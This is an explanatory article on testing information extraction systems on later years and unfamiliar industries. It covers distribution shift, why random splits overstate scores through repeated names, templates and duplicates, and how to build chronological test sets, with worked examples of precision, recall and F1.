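# Testing information extraction on later years and unfamiliar industries

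## What does it mean to test an extraction system out of distribution?

Information extraction turns running text into structured records. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the task with the example of an analyst who wants to know how airline shares react to fare increases. The share prices are already in a database, but the airline's name, the size of the increase and its date have to be extracted from news articles.

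Before people rely on an extraction system, they test it on documents that human annotators have already labeled with the right answers. Usually those documents come from the same collection as the ones the system learned from. In use, the system processes other documents, such as next year's reports or reports from an industry that the collection never covered. An out-of-distribution test uses documents that differ from the training documents in a known respect, which here is time or industry.

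### From a report to a record

Here is an invented one-sentence company report: "Brennick Cement, a subsidiary of Halvorsen Group, reported revenue of €412.0 million for 2023, up from €398.5 million in 2022, as prices in the Baltic region recovered."

Brennick Cement and Halvorsen Group are entities, which are names with a type, here "company". "Subsidiary of" is a relation, which links one entity to another. Revenue for the reporting year is a numeric field with the value €412.0 million. Jurafsky and Martin call filling in such fields "template filling". The template in their airline example has slots for the airline that moved first, the amount, the date and the airline that followed.

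A label schema is the fixed list of entity types, relations or fields that a system has to extract. Schemas vary widely in size. The best-known entity benchmark, described in Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, has four types: persons, locations, organisations and miscellaneous entities. *FiNER* (Loukas, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2022) uses 139 types for the amounts in US company filings, the most frequent of about 6,000. With so many types, an amount alone gives little indication of which type applies. Both amounts in the Brennick sentence are revenue, and only the words around them show which one belongs to 2023.

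Some collections have no fixed schema. *VERDICT* (2026) combines training documents that share one list of 33 fields with others that use whatever field names are printed on the page. A fixed list makes comparisons across years or industries much easier, because the task can stay the same while the documents change.

### Precision, recall and F1

The common rule for scoring an extraction is exact match. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, for example, give credit only if the system finds the whole entity and assigns it the right type. If the system returns "Halvorsen" instead of "Halvorsen Group", it gets no credit. The mistake also counts as two errors, because the system has returned a wrong item and missed a right one.

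The rule must also specify how to compare amounts. A scorer that compares strings will treat "€412.0 million" and "412,000,000" as different answers, although they are the same sum. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends that annotators store the wording on the page and the normalised value separately, so that evaluators can tell a misread figure from a wrongly converted one. Scores on two test sets are comparable only if the scorer treats amounts the same way in both.

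Suppose the schema asks for companies, subsidiary relations and current revenue. The Brennick sentence then contains four correct facts: two companies, one relation and one amount. A system returns five items and gets three right, the two companies and the relation. Its two errors are giving €398.5 million as the current revenue and listing "Baltic" as a company.

- Precision, the share of returned items that are right, is 3/5 = 0.60.
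- Recall, the share of right items that the system returned, is 3/4 = 0.75.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A system that returned only "Brennick Cement" would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.25. The ordinary average would be 0.63, but F1 would be 0.40.

F1 scores for many labels can be combined in different ways. Micro F1 pools all items, so frequent labels dominate it. Macro F1 averages the scores for each label, giving rare labels the same weight as frequent ones. Loukas and colleagues report both. One of their models, a version of the language model BERT that they trained on the filings, reached a micro F1 of 75.1 and a macro F1 of 72.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

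### The same-distribution assumption

Developers normally divide their annotated documents into three sets. The system learns from the training set, and developers use the development set to choose settings, such as how long to train. They use the test set to compute the final score and should not use it before then, because choosing settings to suit the test documents would make the score unreliable.

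The simplest way to divide documents into training and test data is a random split, in which chance decides where each document goes. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) note in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades researchers required only that training and test data be different, and typically ensured this by splitting at random. This practice assumes that all documents, including those the system will process later, are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that they are independent draws from the same distribution.

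If the assumption holds, the test score is a fair estimate of future performance, apart from random variation in which sentences end up in the test set. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder estimated that variation by resampling the test sentences 250 times, and reported a margin of 0.7 points either way for the best English F1 of 88.76. But resampling only draws sentences already in the test set, so the margin doesn't measure how the score would change on news from another year.

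The assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed is doubtful for business documents. Lonkar points out that several invoices from one supplier are not necessarily independent observations. Documents from another year or industry may also follow a different distribution, which is one reason scores on random splits tend to be higher than scores in use. Jurafsky and Martin note that relation extraction systems trained on hand-labelled text can be very accurate if the test set is similar enough to the training set, but generalise poorly to other genres.

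### Three ways in which documents can change

Write x for a text and y for the correct records that belong to it. The distribution of annotated documents is then P(x,y), and it splits into two factors:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes how often each text occurs, and P(y|x) describes which records are correct for a given text. A test is out of distribution if either factor differs between the training and test documents.

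The distribution of texts, P(x), can change while the distribution of correct answers for a given text, P(y|x), stays the same. This is usually called covariate shift. For example, a model trained on manufacturers' reports, which use terms such as "revenue" and "net sales", may then have to read an insurer's report, which uses "premiums earned". The correct answer for the insurer's sentence hasn't changed, but the model has had no such sentences to learn from.

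**The frequency of labels changes.** We can describe this shift by factoring the distribution the other way round, as P(y) P(x|y), and letting P(y) change while P(x|y) stays fixed. Suppose that in the training years 80% of the charges in company reports are for restructuring and 20% are for impairments (assets that have lost value), and that companies use the bare sentence "We recorded a charge of €5 million" for 20% of restructuring charges and 10% of impairments. Then 16% of all charges are restructuring charges reported with this sentence and 2% are impairments reported with it, so "restructuring" is the right label for the sentence 89% of the time (0.16/0.18).

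Then a recession reverses the proportions, to 20% restructuring and 80% impairments, while companies phrase things exactly as before. The same calculation now gives 0.04 against 0.08, so "restructuring" is right only 33% of the time and impairment becomes the best guess. When label frequencies change and P(x|y) does not, P(y|x) changes as well, an effect that *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) includes in its table of shifts. Micro F1 also falls when the harder labels become more common, even if the model handles each label as well as it did before.

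**The right label for the same text changes.** Suppose a revised accounting rule counts payments due on long leases as debt, where companies used to list them as commitments. The sentence "We owe €30 million on our warehouse leases" then gets one label in older reports and another in newer ones. P(y|x) has changed because the task has. A model could not infer the new rule from old reports, however well it handled language, and Hupkes and colleagues remark that it is unclear what good generalisation would mean when the same example has contradictory labels. They also describe adding the missing context to the input as a solution. Here, a note stating which rule applies would remove the contradiction. The problem arises in real company filings, where, according to Loukas and colleagues, the official tags change periodically.

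Papers name these shifts inconsistently. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) follows the common usage, in which "label shift" means a change in label frequencies and "concept shift" means a change in the correct label for a given input. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for the second kind of change. It is therefore safer to identify a shift by which probability the paper varies than by the name it uses.

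*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* also separates the mathematical form of a shift from its real-world cause, and lists the passing of time among the main causes. A change of industry is a cause in the same sense. Neither determines the form of the shift, since a new year can bring new vocabulary, a different mix of labels and a revised rule all at once. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) gives an example, in which the extraction of events and time expressions moves from news to hospital records and both the vocabulary and the labels differ substantially. The genre and the writers also change, so the comparison involves a source shift (a change in who wrote the documents, or in what form) as well as a change of subject.

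### Time-shifted and industry-shifted test sets

A time-shifted test set consists of documents written after the training period ends. Loukas and colleagues built one from filings from 2016 to 2020 by putting the sentences in chronological order and using the first 80% for training, the next 10% for development and the last 10% for testing. The English half of the CoNLL-2003 benchmark also has a small time shift, since its training articles come from the end of August 1996 and its test articles from December of that year. The German training, development and test sets all come from a single week.

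*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well neural networks perform over time, divides its data into periods. Periods up to the end of training count as in-distribution, and the study tests only on the 30% of their items that it held back from training. Later periods count as out-of-distribution, and the study can test on every item in them because none was available for training.

An industry-shifted test set contains only documents from industries that are absent from the training set. For example, a model might be trained on reports from banks, retailers and cement makers, then tested on reports from hospitals and airlines.

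The gap is a model's in-distribution score minus its out-of-distribution score. If a model reaches an F1 of 0.85 on held-back reports from its training years and 0.78 on reports from later years, its gap is 0.07, or 7 points. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) report such gaps throughout *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets mostly outside extraction. One of their models, which completes program code, scored 75.4% on code from projects in its training data and 67.9% on code from other projects, a gap of 7.5 points. They warn that the gap can be misleading, because the second set of documents may be harder even for a model trained on similar documents.

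A test set can span many years and industries even if all of them also appear in the training data. Koh and colleagues distinguish domain generalisation, where the training and test domains do not overlap, from subpopulation shift, where every test domain also occurs in training but in different proportions. Their satellite-image dataset combines the two, with test images from later years than the training images but from the same regions.

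A test set can cover many industries and years without including any that were withheld while the system was developed. *Scope3Trace* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system that extracts greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Its main test set has 200 reports from 11 sectors and 4 reporting years, but the paper describes no sector or year as missing from the 20 reports used to develop the system's rules and prompts. The paper also reports what it calls an out-of-distribution test, on 30 reports from companies that appear nowhere else in the data, and the share of exact matches fell from 0.96 to 0.93. This is useful evidence about new companies, but not about new industries or later years, because the researchers only made sure that the companies were new.

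*VERDICT* uses the same term in yet another sense. Its out-of-distribution documents are shareholding notices and foreign-agent filings, which come from unrelated collections and have their own fields. If a score dropped on these documents, the cause could be the fields, the layout or the source, so readers could not attribute the drop to time or industry. An out-of-distribution score is therefore not very informative unless the paper also states which documents it kept out of training and by what criterion.

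"Training" means different things for fine-tuned and prompted models. A fine-tuned model has had its weights adjusted on labelled examples of the extraction task, so its developers can list the years and industries it learned from. A prompted model is a general language model that gets only instructions and perhaps a few examples. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this approach with a request to list each entity and its type. Because a prompted model has already been trained on vast amounts of text, it is harder to say which years and industries are absent from its training.

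## Why do random splits overstate extraction performance?

Documents in one collection name the same companies, follow the same forms, report the same events and share the phrasing of their time. A random split usually puts related documents in both the training and test sets, so a model can answer part of the test from what it memorized in training.

Suppose each document has an 80% chance of going into the training set, and a name occurs in three documents. If one of them is a test document, the chance that at least one of the other two is in training is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. For a name that occurs in k documents, the chance is 1 − 0.2^(k−1). So the training set will contain most of the names, forms and sentences that recur in the collection. Next year's documents will also contain names and forms that occur nowhere in the collection, and a random split cannot test the model on those.

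### Recurring names

If the training documents label "Halvorsen Group" as a company forty times, a model can label it correctly in a test document without using the rest of the sentence. Researchers measure this by dividing the test mentions into seen mentions, whose exact wording occurs with a label in the training data, and unseen mentions, which are all the others.

*Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (Taillé, Guigue and colleagues, 2021) did this for the standard test sets of three benchmarks. It also tested a pure copying rule, which gives every mention that occurs in the training set its most frequent label there and finds no other mentions. The table compares this rule with PURE, a neural system that first finds entities and then classifies the relations between them. All scores are F1 for entities.

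| Benchmark | Share of mentions seen | Copying rule, all mentions | PURE, all mentions | PURE, seen | PURE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE05 | 82% | 55.1 | 88.7 | 90.5 | 80.0 |
| CoNLL04 | 50% | 59.7 | 88.4 | 95.0 | 81.8 |
| SciERC | 23% | 20.1 | 67.2 | 78.0 | 63.8 |

A rule that copies labels from the training data and ignores context reaches an F1 of almost 60 on CoNLL04. It does slightly worse on ACE05, even though far more of the mentions there appear in the training data. Many ACE05 mentions are pronouns and common nouns, and "it" can have any of the entity types, whereas "President Kennedy" is always a person. How well copying works therefore depends on both how many mentions recur and how consistent their labels are.

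Comparing only exact wording also misses some of the overlap between training and test data. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) compares the training and test sets of several biomedical collections by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in either set. In CellLink, the overlap is 9.1% for the wording of mentions but 40.6% for the concepts they refer to. Many of the test mentions with new wording therefore refer to concepts already in the training data.

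Newer models also find seen names more often than unseen ones. In *Padārtha*, Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested several models on names in the Sanskrit epic *Mahābhārata*. With five broad entity types, a fine-tuned Gemma-4-12B found 77.0% of seen mentions and 27.2% of unseen ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which they only prompted, found 86.3% and 67.2%.

Gemini's results are a reason not to attribute the whole gap to memorisation. It was not fine-tuned on these labels, yet it still did 19 points worse on unseen mentions, probably partly because unseen names are rarer and harder. But its prompts included five training examples chosen for their similarity to the test verse, so some of the seen names may have appeared there.

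### Shared templates

Invoices from one supplier look alike, and so do copies of one application form. In *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* (2023), Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues looked for such repetition in two widely used benchmarks. In SROIE, a set of scanned receipts, 75% of the official test documents share a template with a training document. In FUNSD, a set of scanned forms, 16% of the test documents do (8 of 50).

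For the receipts, the researchers treated all those from one business as one template. For the forms, they compared the printed questions:

Overlap(A, B) = number of questions in both forms / number of questions in the longer form

Forms with an overlap of at least 0.7 counted as the same template. If one form has 20 questions, another has 18 and they share 15, the overlap is 15/20 = 0.75, so they count as the same template. The researchers then made grouped splits that kept each template on one side, and trained 14 models on both the official and the new splits.

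On the receipts, average F1 fell from 94.34 to 85.60 and the best score from 96.55 to 89.38. Models that read only the text lost 10.5 points on average, while models that also use the layout or the image lost 7.5. On the forms, which had much less repetition to remove, the text-only models lost 3.5 points and the others 0.5, and a few models gained slightly.

These results fit the idea that template repetition inflates scores, but they don't separate the effect of repeated layouts from that of repeated answers. The business's name and address are two of the four fields that a system has to extract from SROIE, so a receipt with a familiar template also repeats half of the answers from training. The new split removes recurring names and layouts together. It also tests on different receipts, which may be harder in themselves.

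Registration filings by foreign agents show the effect of layout more clearly, because the names differ from one filing to the next even when the form is the same. *VRDU* (2022), the benchmark that introduced them, found that fine-tuned models do well on new documents with a familiar layout and worse on new layouts. Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025), in *Problem Solved?*, measured the difference again with a scorer that accepts near matches. The F1 of LayoutLMv3, a fine-tuned model that uses text, layout and image, fell from 0.603 on a known template to 0.194 on an unseen one. The F1 of GPT-4o with image input fell only from 0.902 to 0.897, because they prompted it without fine-tuning and it had learned no template from the training documents.

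### Documents that report the same event

When one company buys another, both publish the news and several newspapers repeat it. If one report is in the training set, a model can learn the fact and return it for another report in the test set without working out what that report says.

Taillé and colleagues therefore applied their division to relations too. In both ACE05 and CoNLL04, 23% of the test relations also occur in the training set, with the same two entities in the same roles. On CoNLL04, SpERT, another neural system, reached an F1 of 91.4 on these repeated relations. Its F1 was 66.9 where only one of the two entities had appeared in its role in training, and 58.5 where neither had.

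They then checked whether the models were using the sentence at all by swapping the two people in test sentences about killings, so that a sentence about John Wilkes Booth assassinating President Lincoln became one about Lincoln assassinating Booth. SpERT's F1 on the relation in the sentence fell from 86.2 to 35.0, and it scored 57.8 on the original relation, which the sentence no longer expressed. PURE did better, with 52.3 on the new relation and 14.3 on the old one. The researchers add that the remembered facts may come partly from the underlying language models' training text, not only from the labelled examples.

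Random splits can also put the same sentence in both the training and test sets. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, studied AIMed, a dataset for extracting protein interactions. A sentence that names three proteins yields one item for each pair, identical except for which pair is marked, and a random split can separate these items. When the researchers kept all items from the same source document together, the F1 of the fine-tuned model BioBERT fell from 77.9 to 64.4, and two other models lost about as much. Recurring names can't explain this drop, because the researchers had replaced every protein name with a placeholder.

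Even a split by document is not always enough, since collections contain near-copies. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, removed duplicates before setting aside 1% of the documents at random. It then measured what share of each held-out document's five-word sequences also occurred in the training data. For 51 of 2,944 documents, the share was at least 90%. These were newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice and a book that two libraries had scanned. The paper moved all 180 documents with a share of 50% or more back into the training data.

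### The phrasing of an organisation or a period

Organisations reuse their own wording. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) used language models to separate the boilerplate of official decisions from the specific content, then swapped the content between decisions that share a template. When GPT-5 did the separation, the rebuilt documents differed from the real ones by less than 1% of their words, so the boilerplate was almost identical from one such decision to the next. A model trained on these decisions can learn which stock phrase comes just before the amount, but this won't help it with documents from an organisation that uses other phrases.

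Wording also changes over time. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of news headlines, where "US" became more common between 1994 and 2004 and "U.S." less common. A model trained to write headlines on the first five years used "U.S." more often than one trained on the next five. A random split puts headlines from every year in the training set, so the model has already seen the spelling used in the test headlines.

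The most direct comparison of the two kinds of split comes from *EUROPA* (Salaün, Piedboeuf and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,833 judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The task is to produce the keyphrases that the court attaches to each judgment, such as "old-age insurance". This is close to information extraction, but there is no label schema, and a model has to compose about half of the keyphrases because they do not occur in the text. Producing the keyphrases that do occur in the text ("present" keyphrases) is closer to extraction.

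The researchers trained mBART50 under a random split and a chronological one. The chronological split used judgments up to 2010 for training and those from 2016 to 2023 for testing. On present keyphrases, the model's F1 was 41.5 with the random split and 27.4 with the chronological split. On absent keyphrases, it was 18.1 and 7.0, respectively.

These differences probably overstate the effect of changing language and law, because the court also attached more keyphrases to each judgment over time, from an average of 5.4 in the training years to 10.5 in the test years. A model that still produced 5.4 keyphrases per judgment, all correct, would have a recall of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.68 on the later judgments. Each judgment also exists in up to 24 languages. A split by date keeps these versions together because they share a date, but a random split does so only if it assigns whole judgments rather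 than individual language versions.

### How the share of seen mentions sets the score

Overall recall is an average of the recall on seen and on unseen mentions, weighted by how common each kind is. If s is the share of test mentions that are seen, then:

Recall = s × (recall on seen) + (1 − s) × (recall on unseen)

Suppose a model finds 95% of seen mentions and 70% of unseen ones. On a random split where 70% of mentions are seen, its recall is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.875. On reports from companies that are mostly absent from the training data, only 40% of mentions are seen, and its recall is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.80. Recall drops by 7.5 points even though the model is just as good at each kind of mention.

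Sarkar and colleagues deliberately chose test verses with rare names, so only 49.5% of the mentions were seen. For the fine-tuned Gemma, the formula gives 0.495 × 77.0 + 0.505 × 27.2 = 51.9, which matches the measured recall. The prompted Gemini had a recall of 76.7, a lead of 25 points. If 80% of the mentions had been seen, and each model's recall on seen and unseen mentions had stayed the same, Gemma's overall recall would have been 67.0 and Gemini's 82.5, a lead of 15 points. The choice of test set therefore affects comparisons between models as well as their scores.

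Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, found a case where a random split hid which model was better. Assigning product codes to lines in purchase records is classification, not extraction, but it has the same problem because organisations keep buying the same things. On purchases by Washington State agencies, a method that looks up the most similar training line had an accuracy of 87.5% under a random split, and DistilBERT, a fine-tuned language model, had 87.1%. When Gupta kept all lines with the same text on the same side of the split, the lookup method fell to 79.5% and DistilBERT to 83.0%. The lookup method gains more from repeated items because it returns the code stored with the matching training line.

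The same study includes a split by time, which shows that the mix of items usually explains only part of the drop in performance. On California's purchase orders, DistilBERT scored 43.8% under the random split and 40.4% on a later year. Roughly half of that drop came from a fall in the share of repeated lines, from 58% to about 51%. The other half came from lower accuracy on both repeated and non-repeated lines.

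Scoring seen and unseen items separately also gives better forecasts of performance in use. In a commercial product, human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the suggested codes for items that had no earlier code to copy, close to Gupta's two best estimates for new text in the California data, 31.9% and 34.8%. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because it rests on 1,084 suggestions, acceptance rates varied by about nine percentage points between the three customers, and Gupta founded the company that sells the product.

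### Random splits compared with newly collected data

Søgaard and colleagues were replying to Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick, who argued in 2019 that researchers should use random splits instead of the standard split that comes with a dataset. Gorman and Bedrick had found that the ranking of part-of-speech taggers, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on, often changed when they redrew the split. Søgaard and colleagues asked how well any division of an old dataset predicts performance on new data.

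They compared several ways of dividing the data for seven language tasks. Besides random splits, they tried putting the longest sentences in the test set, and "adversarial" splits that make the test set as different from the training set as possible. They then scored the models on new samples that users would expect them to handle, such as the next day's tweets or headlines from a later year. To put most of the tasks on one scale, they computed how much of a random guesser's error a model removes:

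Error reduction = (model's score − guesser's score) / (1 − guesser's score)

Random splits overstated performance on all seven tasks. The gap was largest for detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, where the error reduction was 0.81 on random splits and 0.45 on new samples. For part-of-speech tagging, it was 0.962 on random splits and 0.927 on the new sample. Adversarial splits gave the closest results to the new samples on average, but still overstated performance on four of the seven tasks. The type of split also affected how models ranked. Removing the tagger's final layer lowered its result on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930.

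None of the seven tasks is information extraction. The nearest is part-of-speech tagging, which also assigns labels to words in a sentence, but its training articles came from the *Wall Street Journal* and its new sample came from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The source therefore changed, and the researchers note that differences between annotators might explain the result. The comparisons based purely on time are cleaner and show smaller differences. The error reduction fell from 0.125 to 0.091 for predicting emojis and from 0.681 to 0.618 for classifying news. The direction is consistent, but the largest figures in the study should not be taken as typical of the effect of time.

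### When a random split gives the right answer

A random split estimates how a model will perform on more documents of the same kind, which is sometimes what its users need to know. For example, a company that receives invoices from the same few hundred suppliers every month will keep seeing the same names and templates. Elangovan and colleagues accept that memorising is not necessarily a disadvantage if the training data are large and varied enough.

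Repetition also continues after a cut-off date, since the same buyers and companies appear before and after it. In Gupta's test sets from later periods, 52% of the California lines and 27% of the Washington lines repeated text from the training years. A test that excluded all familiar items would therefore underestimate future performance for those agencies.

The best experimental support for random splits comes from Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*. They tested four types of model on dividing words into meaningful parts ("avocado" + "s") in 19 languages. They set aside a new test sample and divided the remaining words into training and evaluation sets, either at random or adversarially. When the new sample was also drawn at random, scores from random splits did not differ noticeably from scores on the new sample. Adversarial splits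 gave scores that were much too low. Model rankings from random splits also carried over to new samples more consistently than rankings from adversarial splits.

This is consistent with the findings of Søgaard and colleagues, because the two studies used different kinds of new data. Liu and Dorr took theirs from the same word lists as the training data. They also kept only one copy of each word, because a model could copy the answer for a repeated one. This removed the most direct cause of inflated scores before they split the data. Their result supports random splits when the collection has no exact repeats and future data resemble past data.

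The other advantage of random splits is lower variance. A grouped split has fewer independent units in its test set, so the score depends heavily on which ones are included. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising the structure of forms, keeps each template within a single split and has only 11 templates in its test set. Government and immigration forms make up 27% of the training templates, but the test set has none. Suppose a model's F1 varies between templates with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of an average over 11 templates is then 15/√11, or about 4.5 points, which is larger than many differences between competing models. With 100 templates, it would be 1.5 points.

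A random split of the same forms would give a steadier score, but that steadiness is partly misleading if the system will have to process new templates, because forms that share a template are not independent. Lonkar proposes keeping the random test and adding others, with separate scores for known templates, unseen templates or institutions, and later documents. Users who know roughly what share of their documents follow a known template can then weight the first two scores accordingly, as in the recall formula above.

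## How is a time-shifted test set built?

The usual method is to split a collection of documents by date, train on the older ones and test on the newer ones. Developers have to make several decisions that determine whether they can attribute a lower score on the newer documents to the passage of time.

### Which date counts

One document can have four dates. Suppose Brennick Cement writes its report on 2023 in January 2024 and files it in March, and a researcher downloads it in 2025. If the cutoff is the end of 2023, the report goes in the training set if the researcher sorts documents by the period they describe, and in the test set if the researcher uses any of the other three dates.

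The filing date is usually the best choice for company reports, because a system in use could not receive the document earlier. *GRAB* (Li and Ma, 2025), a benchmark for sorting the risks that US companies disclose, gives every sentence the filing year of its report. The period described is more useful when the question is about events, such as whether a model trained before a recession can handle reports on the recession years. The date of writing matters most for changes in style. The date of collection is a poor substitute, since a download from 2025 can include a report from 2010.

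A label can have a different date from its text. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does "Post-Call" Begin?*, studied benchmarks that predict share prices from earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. A chronological split keeps future calls out of the training set, but the price change to be predicted may still start before the call has ended. The researchers measured the price change for 552 calls from two starting points, one near the start of the call and one after its estimated end, and the direction of the change differed for 9.4% of the calls. The study covers prediction, but a similar problem can arise in extraction when labels come from a separate record that someone later corrects. Storing the date of the label as well as the date of the text helps in such cases.

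### The cutoff

Developers can set the cutoffs by share of the data or by calendar date. Loukas and colleagues split FiNER-139, their five-year dataset of US company filings, by share, with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. This fixes the size of each set but not the period it covers. If the sentences were spread evenly over the five years, the development and test sets would cover about six months each. Companies file in seasonal waves, so six months can contain a different mix of annual and quarterly reports from the training years. Li and Ma instead split by calendar year, using data up to 2022 for training, 2023 for development, and 2024 and 2025 for testing. Their sets hold 79%, 7% and 14% of the sentences, so the test set is twice the size of the development set.

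The time gap between training and test documents should match how long people will use the model before retraining it. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, trained a classifier to tell which of two records from the same hard drive came first. Its AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) was 0.525 for records a month apart and 0.734 for records three to six months apart. A test on records from the following month would therefore reveal little about performance half a year later. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) trains on articles up to the end of March 2025 and tests on articles from June onwards, and describes this short gap as "near-temporal".

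Choosing the cutoff before looking at the scores is also important. For *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of dated images, hospital records and short texts, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) considered splits from 40% early and 60% late data to 80% early and 20% late, and kept the one with the largest drop in accuracy. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to challenge methods for coping with change, but it gives a larger drop than a cutoff chosen for other reasons.

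A test set for prompted models also has to account for when the models were trained, because their training data may include the test documents. *RATIO* (2026), a benchmark for searching scientific papers, addresses this by testing only on papers that appeared after every model it evaluates was released.

### An interval between training and testing

Consecutive annual reports from the same company share some figures. Each US annual report shows two years of balance sheets and three years of income and cash flow statements (Martin, 2026, *Reclassified to Conform*). If training ends with reports on 2021 and testing starts with reports on 2022, the income statements in both years' reports cover 2020 and 2021. A fine-tuned model may then have seen up to two thirds of the figures in a test statement, along with their labels.

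The 2024 income statement is the first that has no year in common with the 2021 report, so complete separation means leaving out two years of reports, or one year if the system only reads balance sheets. This discards a lot of data, and the reports a system processes in use will repeat old figures too. Another option is to keep all the reports but score only the amounts for the newest year.

### The development set and the in-distribution test set

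Developers usually place the development set between the training and test periods, as Loukas et al. and Li and Ma did. They then choose settings that work on text slightly newer than the training data, which is what the model will have to handle. But the model doesn't learn from the most recent documents before the test period. Once the settings are final, developers can retrain on the training and development sets together, still without using the test set. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* tuned its models on articles from April and May and used the test set once.

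To measure the gap, developers have to hold back some documents from the training years as an in-distribution test set, because a split into three consecutive periods does not include one. Yao and colleagues held back 10% of the examples from each training period, or 20% for the hospital records. On FiNER-139, BERT and eight variants scored 2.9 to 3.5 points lower in micro F1 on the test set than on the development set. That difference does not measure the gap, because both sets are later than the training data, and choosing settings on the development set tends to raise the score there.

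### Keeping the annotation constant

The label schema, annotation guidelines and scoring rule should be the same before and after the cutoff. Label quality should be similar too, since a model loses points whenever it disagrees with a wrong label.

Aavang, Rizzi and colleagues (2025) had a finance professional look for errors in 100 entries from each set of *HiFi-KPI*, a dataset of tagged amounts from US company filings. To limit the effect of fatigue, they presented half of the entries in the order training, development, test and the other half in reverse. The professional found errors in 4.7% of the tagged amounts in the training entries, 5.0% in the development entries and 7.0% in the test entries. These samples are too small to establish that the difference was real, but if it was, it could have lowered a perfect model's score on the test set by about two points. The researchers then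 filtered out faulty entries and repeated the check on new samples, which turned up 7 errors in 814 amounts. The check covered each amount's position, date, currency and value, but not the choice of tag, which the researchers considered too complex to assess.

### Duplicates, size and label mix

Lonkar recommends keeping near-duplicates in the same set. Splitting by date doesn't ensure this, because companies copy paragraphs from last year's report into this year's. Developers can remove sentences that occur word for word in more than one set if they want to measure performance on new text. Real reports will still contain copied paragraphs, so a test of performance on new reports needs to keep them. To measure both, developers can mark the copied passages and score them separately.

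The test set also needs enough examples of each label. FiNER-139 has 108,378 test sentences, but a label needed only 1,000 uses in the whole dataset to be included. If those uses are spread evenly, about 100 are in the test set. For a model that finds 75% of them, the standard error of recall is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.043, or 4.3 points. The error is larger if many of the uses come from the same few companies. A change of three or four points on such a label could easily be due to chance.

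Developers should also compare the label mix on the two sides of the split, but they shouldn't force it to match, because a change in the mix may be part of how later documents differ. Yao and colleagues found that label proportions changed over time in all their classification datasets. Scoring each label separately helps to show whether a model is worse at recognising particular labels in later documents or whether difficult labels are just more common there.

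### Three designs

Re-splitting an existing collection requires no new annotation and keeps the source and genre nearly constant. FiNER-139, the simplest case, uses the same two cutoff dates for every company, and all its test sentences are at least as recent as its development sentences. The split does not control which companies or types of report end up in each set.

HiFi-KPI relaxes chronological order somewhat to make its development and test sets more alike. It contains reports from January 2017 to the start of June 2024, and the training period ends on October 31, 2023. That left seven months for both development and testing, in which most companies file only one annual report. If a single date had separated the two sets, the annual reports in one would have come mostly from companies that report early, and those in the other mostly from companies that report late.

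Aavang and colleagues therefore gave each company its own second cutoff, which divided its filings as evenly as possible between the development and test sets. If a company had only one filing, they assigned it to one of the sets at random. As a result, 89.88% of the companies in the development set also appear in the test set, and settings that work on one set are more likely to work on the other. But one company's test report can be older than another company's development report. The two sets cover the same seven months, so the test doesn't measure how performance changes from one later period to the next.

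Another design is to collect new text that matches an old test set, as CoNLL++ does for the CoNLL-2003 benchmark. Researchers collect documents from the same source and genre and annotate them according to the original guidelines. The old test set then serves as the in-distribution test set, and existing models need no retraining. The new documents should match the old ones in source but not in content, because picking articles about the same people and topics would remove part of the change the test is meant to measure. The new annotators may also interpret the guidelines differently than the original annotators did. Researchers can estimate this difference by having the new annotators relabel some of the old documents, mixed in with the new ones.

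The most expensive design trains and tests on every pair of periods. *Drift Happens* arranges the results in a matrix:

M_ij = score of the model trained on data up to period i, tested on period j

Training one model for each of ten yearly periods and testing every model on all ten gives 100 scores. Every model does badly on a year that is difficult in itself, whereas if models become outdated, scores fall as the time between training and test data grows. The models in *Drift Happens* learn from all the data up to their cutoff, so those with later cutoffs also have more training data. Training on equally large samples from single years would remove this difference, but each model would then learn from much less text.

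### A date cut does not withhold companies

When a cutoff date divides the documents, the same company can appear in both the training set and the test set. Brennick Cement files a report every year, so its earlier reports are in the training set and its later ones are in the test set. A fine-tuned model may already have learned the company's name, its subsidiaries and the way it words its notes.

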